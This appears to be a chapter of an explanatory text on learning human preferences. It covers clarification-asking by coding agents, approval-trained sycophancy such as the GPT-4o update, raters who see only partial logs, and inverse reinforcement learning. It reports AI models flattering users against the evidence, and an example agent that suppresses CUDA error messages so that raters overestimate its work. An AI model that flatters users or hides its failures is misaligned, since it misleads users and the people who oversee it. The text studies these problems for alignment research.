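*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often coding agents ask for clarification when a request is unclear, and how much asking helps. The researchers started with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from the public code repositories of 12 Python projects, with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. They had a language model, GPT-4o, write a shorter version of each issue that kept the technical terms but dropped much of the detail. They then ran the agents under three conditions: with the full issue, with only the short version and no way to ask questions, and with the short version and a requirement to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played this user, who had the full issue and the locations of the files that needed changing.

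Every model did significantly better when it asked questions, with success rates up to 74% higher in relative terms, but none fully made up for the missing detail. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with the full issue, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 80%, and two open-weight models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, between 50 and 60%.

In that experiment the researchers required the agents to ask questions. Without that requirement, the models almost never asked, even when the short version was missing essential information. A second experiment tested whether they could tell when they needed to ask. Each agent received either the full or the short version, along with one of three instructions about asking. The neutral instruction allowed questions if anything was unclear, and the strongest told the agent that asking was critical to success. In the table, "missed"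 is the share of short issues on which the agent asked nothing, and "needless" is the share of full issues on which it asked anyway.

| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
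| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, even when nothing was missing, but made Deepseek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. Most of these models seem to have had a general tendency to ask or not to ask, and little ability to notice what a particular request left out.

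Agents also didn't always use the answers to their questions. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the user, measured by comparing the meaning of the text before and after the questions. But Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. Its success rate was slightly lower with this information than without it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to a fixed routine for this type of problem, which the model followed whatever the user told it.

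These results have several limitations. The shortened issues contained less detail than the vague issues real people write, which tend to include error messages and code fragments. The simulated user may also have been more cooperative than a real one. Some models may have seen the original issues in training, which would let them fill in missing details from memory and make working without asking questions look safer than it is. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

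### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asked for clarification every time, as Llama nearly did, would rarely fail to ask when it needed to, but users would soon stop reading its questions. How often an agent should ask depends on what share of requests are incomplete. That share was about half in the experiment and is probably lower in ordinary work.

If 20 of 100 requests were incomplete, Claude Sonnet 3.5's rates imply that it would miss about 16 necessary questions and ask no needless ones under the neutral instruction. Under the strong instruction, it would miss only 2 but ask about 29 needless ones. The strong instruction is therefore better if a missed question is at least twice as harmful as a needless one. If only 2 of the 100 requests were incomplete, the strong instruction would prevent between one and two missed questions but add 35 needless ones, so a missed question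 would have to be about 25 times as harmful.

A wrong guess about a small code change often won't do 25 times as much harm as interrupting the developer with a question, since it may mean only a few minutes of rework. Wrongly deleting a storage volume easily could. A single rule about how often to ask will be wrong for one of these cases, so an agent does better to ask more readily before actions that nobody can undo. Railway's 48-hour delay reduces the need for questions by making a wrong guess less harmful. Questions can also pile up, as they did for Waymo's staff in the San Francisco power cut.

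The content of the questions also matters. Llama averaged 2.6 questions per issue, many of them too general to be useful, such as whether any workarounds existed. Qwen asked about six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four, but they gained nearly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about things they couldn't find there, such as how the program should behave. Deepseek often asked about implementation details that a user reporting a bug wouldn't know.

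*Asking What Matters* (2026) limits the agent to a single round of clarification and measures how much different types of information contribute to success on software tasks. It then uses the results to design the training reward. It also surveys other approaches, including agents that ask when an explicit estimate of their uncertainty is high, and policies tuned to balance success against the burden on the user.

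### Keeping a record that the agent can correct

Asking a person a question only helps if they know the answer. Crane didn't know that a token for managing domains could delete volumes, so he would have answered wrongly if the agent had asked him what the token could do. An agent has to learn facts like this from the system itself, and it needs somewhere to record them.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built such a record for language-model agents. It has two parts. One describes the current situation, such as which objects are where, and the agent clears it at the end of each task. The other lasts from task to task and contains rules about how the environment responds to actions. Each rule has the form

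C ∧ A ⇒ Y

which means that if condition C holds and the agent does A, then it should observe Y. Because Y is observable, the agent can find out that a rule is false.

The system learns rules without changing the language model itself. Before each action, it predicts the result. If the prediction fails, or if the agent's next decision depends on something it doesn't know, the system writes down one or more possible rules. A new rule doesn't influence the agent's predictions or plans until its supporting evidence comes from enough separate tasks, different objects and independent tests, and the surprise that first suggested the rule can't be the only evidence. Evidence may come from ordinary work or from an experiment the agent runs on purpose. If a rule fails later, the system narrows it to the cases where it still holds, suspends it, or drops it.

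One test used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. An agent relying on the model's built-in assumptions tried to cool the mug while standing at a countertop across the kitchen from the fridge. Nothing happened, and the agent ran out of moves without recovering. EvoBelief had already learned from cooling bread and lettuce that cooling works only when the agent is standing at the open fridge, so it walked there first and finished in ten moves.

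Agents that could use learned rules succeeded on 66.4% of the ALFWorld tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 42.5% for a matched version that couldn't. With GPT-5.4, the rates were 76.1% and 44.8%. The advantage shrinks when agents also get a plain memory of what happened after earlier actions. With that memory and GPT-5.4, an earlier system called WorldEvolver reached 72.4% and EvoBelief reached 76.9%, so remembering past outcomes provides much of the same benefit.

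The strongest evidence for correctable beliefs comes from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent had to open a locked door, and halfway through each series of 40 attempts, the researchers changed which key worked without telling the agent. In the hardest version, EvoBelief succeeded 62% of the time before the switch and 95% after it, while the version without learned rules never succeeded. The researchers had used those series while developing the system, but on new ones it solved 69.6% of the attempts, against 1.3% for the version without learned rules. When they prevented EvoBelief from running its own experiments, its success fell to the level of the unaided model, because it never gathered enough evidence for the important rules.

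EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 standard tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones in a simulated laboratory where agents had to work out a numerical law from their own measurements. The other systems completed none. EvoBelief also completed more of a second set of tasks, about plant nutrients, than the other systems did, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

All of these tests took place in text simulations, where a failed experiment wastes only a few moves. Wang and colleagues accept that actions in real software can be costly or irreversible, and that experiments there would need strict limits or human approval. When EvoBelief has no validated rule for a situation, it relies on the model's built-in expectations unless it recognises that it doesn't know something important and can test it. In the PocketOS case, an agent that had never deleted a Railway volume would have no rule about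 doing so, and deleting one to see what happened would itself cause the disaster. It would need a harmless test, such as creating an empty volume in staging and checking which environments could see it, but it would run that test only if it already doubted that staging was separate.

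## What goes wrong when approval and clicks are taken for what people want?

A coding agent has a written request to interpret, but companies that run chatbots and social networks also learn what people want from weaker evidence, such as a click, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. They can collect millions of these signals at little cost, but they need a model of human behaviour to infer what someone wants from each one. The inference is wrong when the model leaves out another reason for the same behaviour.

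A ranking system counts a click on a headline as interest in the story. But the reader may have clicked because the headline was misleading, made her angry, or was at the top of the page. A chatbot company counts a thumbs-up as a sign that the reply helped. But users usually press the button before acting on the advice, so a thumbs-up may only mean that the reply was friendly or told them they were right. It also comes only from users who bother to press it. When a paid rater prefers one of two answers, training treats that answer as better. But the rater may have chosen it because it was longer or sounded more confident, or because she couldn't check a false claim in it.

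Suppose a man shows a chatbot his plan to spend his savings on a food truck. One reply praises the plan and another points out that he forgot to budget for parking permits. If 60% of raters prefer the praise, a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 assigns it about 0.41 more reward, because e^0.41 / (1 + e^0.41) = 0.60. More ratings would make that number more precise, but it still wouldn't measure how much each reply helps him. A chatbot trained hard enough on this reward will praise nearly every plan, rather than 60% of them, because praise always scores higher. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, which reduces the effect.

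### What Twitter's ranking showed people

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. Their audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

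The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so comparing the two sets helps separate the algorithm's effect from the person's choice of accounts.

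The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with chronological tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
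| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's picks. They liked them less than the chronological ones only when the tweets were political, which was also where the algorithm added the most anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Engagement therefore seems to be reasonable evidence of what people want to see in general but misleading about political tweets, probably because anger also makes people reply and linger. The audit compared finished timelines and didn't trace individual clicks, so it can't show which of the ten predictions was responsible.

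One response is to ask people what they want and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking, from each person's 20 or so tweets, the ten that person most wanted to see. The new timeline contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's. But almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the reader saw fewer tweets from political opponents.

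Whether this is a flaw depends on what the ranking is for. If people sincerely want fewer tweets from their opponents, the timeline reflects their preferences correctly, and the objection is to its effect on politics. But their answers could be misleading. Someone answering questions about 20 tweets may get tired, or may say what sounds respectable. The researchers dropped people who failed attention checks, but they accept that fatigue could still have affected the results. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and the algorithm had chosen about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side for readers to choose.

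When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. This tie-breaking rule came from the researchers' view of a good timeline, and users' answers alone would not have produced it. Clicks alone can't determine what a good timeline is either, because inferring people's goals from their behaviour requires an assumption about how they choose.

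### The GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up is closer to a survey answer than to a click, because the user is deliberately giving an opinion. But it can also mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

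The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed memory and how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

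OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the honest reply to the man with the food truck scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.73. If its weight drops to 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. Each reply's scores on the two signals stay the same, so testing each signal alone would not reveal the problem.

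OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Both the test and the new reward signal therefore relied on the assumption that people approve of what is good for them, and a flattering model was likely to do well on both.

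The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model. It has since called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some users try new models early, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the A/B results are good. The last change matters most, because another approval-based metric would probably have missed the problem too.

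OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own early assessment and contains no measurements. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. In its initial statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI gave the broader explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

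### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them against the evidence, persisted after OpenAI withdrew the update. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, under four conditions. Three instructed the model to put accuracy first, to be mildly agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable. The fourth added no instruction, to show the model's default behaviour.

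In the table, "sided with both" is how often the model cleared both narrators of blame when two posts described the same conflict from opposite sides. "Right under pressure" is its accuracy after a user repeatedly argued for a different answer, and "right on neutral questions" is its accuracy on a general test that included no user opinions.

| Instructions | Sided with both | Right under pressure | Right on neutral questions |
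|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 19% | 82% | 53% |
| None | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| Mildly agreeable | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Strongly agreeable | 63% | 9% | 54% |

The instructions changed whether the model would stick to a correct answer when someone disagreed. They didn't make it less knowledgeable, since the last column hardly changes. Even with no extra instructions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 72 to 80% of the time on three sets of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral.

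Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the default. People also found the accurate version less respectful than the other three and trusted it less than the default. These ratings of particular conversations conflict with surveys, in which people often say they want AI to be truthful. A company that trained on the ratings would move the model away from its most accurate version.

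But the ratings don't show that people want to be agreed with. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so the ratings may partly reflect a colder tone in the accurate version. People rated the two agreeable versions no higher than the default, which suggests that flattery beyond a certain level doesn't win more approval. People discussed opinions with the model, while the accuracy scores came from factual questions, so nobody in the study was choosing a wrong answer over a right one.

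*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared approval with benefit more directly. In two of its experiments, people rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust than a non-sycophantic one and were more likely to say they would use it again. Yet talking to a sycophantic model about a conflict made them less willing to repair it, perhaps because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A thumbs-up after such a conversation would record that the user was pleased, but not that the advice had made the conflict harder to settle.

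### How much of this comes from ratings?

Two recent studies suggest that rating data is only part of the cause of sycophancy. One of them, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. Many earlier measurements of sycophancy counted it as a fault when a model agreed with a correct claim, even though the model was just being accurate.

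In three public collections of human ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. In the collection Anthropic built with paid raters, they preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

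The averages hide large differences between groups of raters. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Part of the difference may come from the task. Someone voting on answers to her own question may pick the one she enjoys, whereas a rater in a study of values may think harder about which answer is right. The assumption that a preferred answer is a better one may therefore be roughly correct for one group and badly wrong for another.

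In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied when sycophancy appears during training, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. They compared copies trained on preferences with earlier copies that had learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. On three sycophancy tests, the earlier copies scored at least 92% as high as the copies trained on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

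These results make it unlikely that ratings are the only source of sycophancy, or even the main one in such models. But they don't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o. The three models were small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on fixed collections of preferences, whereas OpenAI added live approval data from the same users that GPT-4o was then trained to please. Yang and colleagues also argue that developers are responsible for choosing the example answers used in the earlier stage.

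Information about a user should help a model work out what they want, but it can also make the model more willing to accept their mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person had a similar effect, while a long neutral text slightly reduced agreement. The models may therefore be responding to personal context in general as well as to the user's own views. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

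### Raters who see only part of the work

Even a careful rater who isn't swayed by flattery can reward the wrong thing if she can't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, the rater sees a log of only part of what happened in each of the agent's runs, and she compares the logs by how well she thinks each run went. The learning algorithm assumes that she saw the whole run.

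Write *s* for the full course of events, *o*(*s*) for the part the rater sees, and G(*s*) for the true total reward. After seeing *o*, the rater gives each possible course of events *s′* a probability B(*s′* | *o*). The algorithm then learns how good a run looks, which is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible s′

The rater overestimates a run when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues use this to define two failures, each in comparison with the agent that is truly best:

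- Deceptive inflation: the agent looks better on average, and the rater overestimates it by more.
- Overjustification: the agent does worse in reality, and the rater underestimates it by less. The agent has given up something of value to make its good work visible.

They proved that if training on such ratings selects an agent that isn't truly the best, and wouldn't have selected the best one, the chosen agent must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. The agent may not even know that a rater exists, unlike an agent that deliberately exploits its scorer.

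In one of their examples, an agent installs the driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculation. Installing the driver is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally or with an option that discards error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the user loses 1 further point if the agent hides a failure.

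The normal agent gets 11 points or −4, an average of 3.5. The rater can see everything that matters, so the agent's work also looks worth 3.5. The agent that hides errors gets 11 or −5, a worse average of 3.0.

When its installation fails, the log shows only that the driver was installed. The rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent stopped after that step, which would be worth 1 point, and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, which would be worth −5. She therefore values the run at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points, and her average for the agent is (11 + 0.4) / 2 = 5.7. Training selects the agent that hides errors. If the rater compares one open failure with one hidden failure, and β = 1, she prefers the hidden one about 99% of the time.

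Hiding errors would still benefit the agent if the rater were moderately suspicious. With these numbers, the short log looks better than a visible failure unless the rater is more than 83% sure that the agent hid a failure. A rater who knew that this agent always hides its errors would read the short log correctly, and the advantage would disappear.

Too much suspicion causes the second failure. In another example, an agent installs NumPy, a Python package, and the normal log is empty if the installation succeeds. Suppose success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, and each happens half the time. The quiet installation is then worth 2 points on average. The agent can also print a long log that proves success, but the user dislikes reading it, which subtracts 1 point when the installation works and lowers the average to 1.5. If the rater sees an empty log and thinks there is only a 10% chance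 that NumPy is installed, the quiet installation looks worth −0.25, so training selects the long log. If the rater is instead 90% sure that an empty log means success, the agent does best by not installing NumPy at all, because doing nothing also produces an empty log and looks worth 4.5.

Both examples are deliberately simple, and real raters don't calculate expected rewards. Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. They cite two later experimental papers from 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators see only part of the work or have limited time. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings.)

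Modeling what the rater could see and how she interprets silence sometimes lets the learning algorithm infer the true rewards from her choices. In four small simulations where ordinary training chose a worse agent, this correction found the best one in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail because the rater can't see some differences in the agent's behavior. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so her ratings can't show how much she would mind the agent doing so when the installation works. The correction also needs an accurate account of what each rater believes, which nobody has for real people.

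A language model that replaces a human rater can read logs of thousands of lines that a person wouldn't have time for, but someone still has to tell it what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using automated judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down. The same comparison with randomly chosen values sometimes showed an increase and sometimes a decrease.

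## Why can human goals not be read off behaviour alone?

The rater in the CUDA example saw a log that left out part of what the agent did. But even a robot that watched a person for years and missed nothing couldn't work out what she wants from her behaviour alone. Her behaviour depends on both her goals and how well she pursues them, and the robot sees only the combined result.

Inverse reinforcement learning formalises the problem of inferring a person's goals from her behaviour. The learner is given the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It is also given the person's policy, meaning what she does in each state, but not her reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set the task of recovering the reward function, assuming that the person's behaviour is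 optimal.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Call whatever the person does in each state a₁. Her policy is optimal if, for every other action a, the following holds in every state:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a₁ and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under actions a₁ and a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state onwards. The condition therefore requires that her action lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any alternative would lead to.

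If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward function of zero everywhere is therefore always a possible solution. This means any behaviour is consistent with the person wanting nothing at all.

Many less silly solutions also fit. Suppose a woman walks to the library every evening and never to the pub next door. Rewards of 1 for the library and 0 for the pub explain this, but so do 100 and 99, or 1 and −1,000. A robot needs the right pair to suggest a good alternative when the library is shut. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that puts the widest gap between the observed action and the next best one, while capping the rewards and favouring small ones. A computer can find this function quickly, but they offered the method as a heuristic, and the woman's real preference may be mild.

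Some of this ambiguity is harmless. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves a person's preferences unchanged. Watching a person who always chooses optimally in enough different environments can settle much of the rest. If the library shuts and she goes home, the robot learns that she ranks the pub below home. But Armstrong and Mindermann's own result concerns people who make mistakes, and in their case more watching doesn't help.

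### Allowing for mistakes

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to apply the Boltzmann-rational model to actions:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)), summed over every available action a′

Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus the discounted reward the person could expect if she chose well from then on. As before, β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If one of two actions is worth one point more than the other, she picks it 73% of the time when β = 1 and 95% when β = 3.

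This model rules out the zero reward function in the library example, because someone with no preferences would choose at random and sometimes end up in the pub. Some ambiguity remains, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same predictions. The robot therefore can't distinguish a strong preference pursued carelessly from a weak one pursued with care.

The model also assumes that β isn't negative. For a single choice, changing the sign of both β and every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. The woman's evenings at the library are therefore also consistent with her hating the library and reliably choosing what she hates. We can reject this implausible explanation only because of the assumption about β, since nothing she did rules it out.

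Another difficulty is that the Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people depart from their best option in consistent ways. For example, they fear losses more than they value equal gains and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. A learner built to handle only random errors can infer a preference from a repeated mistake, as happened with Alice the procrastinator.

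### The doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example in which behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. A woman is looking for lunch. There is a doughnut shop near where she starts and a vegetarian café further off. The shortest route to the café passes a second branch of the doughnut shop. She takes that route and goes into the second branch.

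Neither preference makes this behaviour optimal. If she wanted doughnuts all along, she could have had them sooner at the nearer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Evans and colleagues explain it with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures her impatience.

Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 4 points to her and the café is worth 8. The nearer branch is 3 steps away, the second branch 4 and the café 6. From the start, the nearer branch counts for 4/4 = 1 point, the second for 4/5 = 0.8 and the café for 8/7 (about 1.14), so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut counts for 4 points and the café, 2 steps away, for 8/3 (about 2.7), so she goes in, although the café is worth twice as much to her. A person who foresaw this would have taken a longer route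 that avoided the second branch.

Evans and colleagues then gave their model data on three lunches by the same simulated person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The model that did account for it gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. The same data led to opposite inferences because the two models made different assumptions about her self-control. A robot using the first model would bring her doughnuts, while one using the second would help her avoid the doughnut shop.

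When Evans and colleagues showed the three lunches to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café. The researchers take this as support for their model, but it is weak support because the margin of error was 7 points either way, so opinion may have been evenly split, and because onlookers can share a mistaken view of someone.

In a separate experiment, participants saw the walk that ended at the second doughnut shop without any background information. They were more likely to suggest that the walker hadn't known about the nearer branch, or that she liked the second one better, than that she had given in to temptation.

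### Every behaviour has many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a theorem about this difficulty. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R).

The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Observed behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

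They construct three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour. The table applies them to the moment the woman reaches the door of the second doughnut shop, and adds a fourth explanation, weak self-control. The full construction applies the three extreme explanations to every moment of her life.

| Planner | Reward for going in | Reward for walking on to the café | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
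| Perfect: always takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Getting her to the doughnuts |
| Perverse: always takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Keeping her away from the doughnuts |
| Fixed habit: goes in whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since she wants nothing |
| Weak self-control: overvalues what is close | 4 | 8 | Getting her to the café |

All four predict that she goes in. We can't tell the first three apart by watching her in new situations, because they are defined in terms of her complete policy, which already covers every situation.

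Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the data, does not rule out the first three explanations in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any program that produces a planner and reward function can be made to produce the policy by adding one instruction, which runs the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The first three consist of the policy and a few extra lines, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.

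A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify each bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something, and ask why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that even a complete record of behaviour leaves many such details open, so the explanation has to add them, but they present this step as a conjecture.

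Their other result doesn't depend on that conjecture. If we change the rewards in the weak self-control explanation from 4 and 8 to −4 and −8, and give her a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before planning as it did originally, she behaves identically. The program is longer by only two changes of sign. A preference for short programs therefore hardly distinguishes a woman who wants the café and gives in to temptation from one who dislikes the doughnut and dislikes the café even more. The two extra operations count slightly against the reversed explanation, but how much depends on the programming language, which is a poor basis for deciding what somebody wants.

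A robot also can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, whatever the robot does, some reward function exists under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. Because human behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, the robot can't rule out this one.

### Unlimited data and computing power

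Paul Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner's task was to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open, even for a simple person in a toy universe.

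He argues that even a perfectly accurate model of the woman's behaviour isn't enough for a robot to do better than she does. The model predicts that she will go into the doughnut shop, and a robot that acts on this prediction alone can only copy her. To do better, it has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. It can't learn this from the model's accuracy, because a model that counts going in as a mistake and one that counts it as her goal make the same prediction.

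Christiano doubts that describing human mistakes is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He also thinks the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue. He accepts that goal inference works in narrow tasks such as driving, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, but he expects it to fail for tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

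Looking inside the person, rather than only at the table of what she does, may not avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this with a game of poker. A woman holds a very strong hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, has the two remaining tens. She can fold or call, which means matching his bet and both players showing their cards. She calls. Two goals with exactly opposite rewards could explain this. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he has the tens.

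If she were a computer program, an observer might be able to tell her goal from the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was high, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it was low. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. With a human brain, the observer would have to work out what each part represents, which again requires assumptions.

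### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann still think it may be possible to learn what people want. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think a few of them might be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data.

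It is difficult to choose assumptions about which human actions are mistakes. A robot could adopt each person's own view of her mistakes, but that view is unstable. People's answers about their values change with the order of the questions. In an experiment on a well-known puzzle about gambles, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. Americans and Indians also explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

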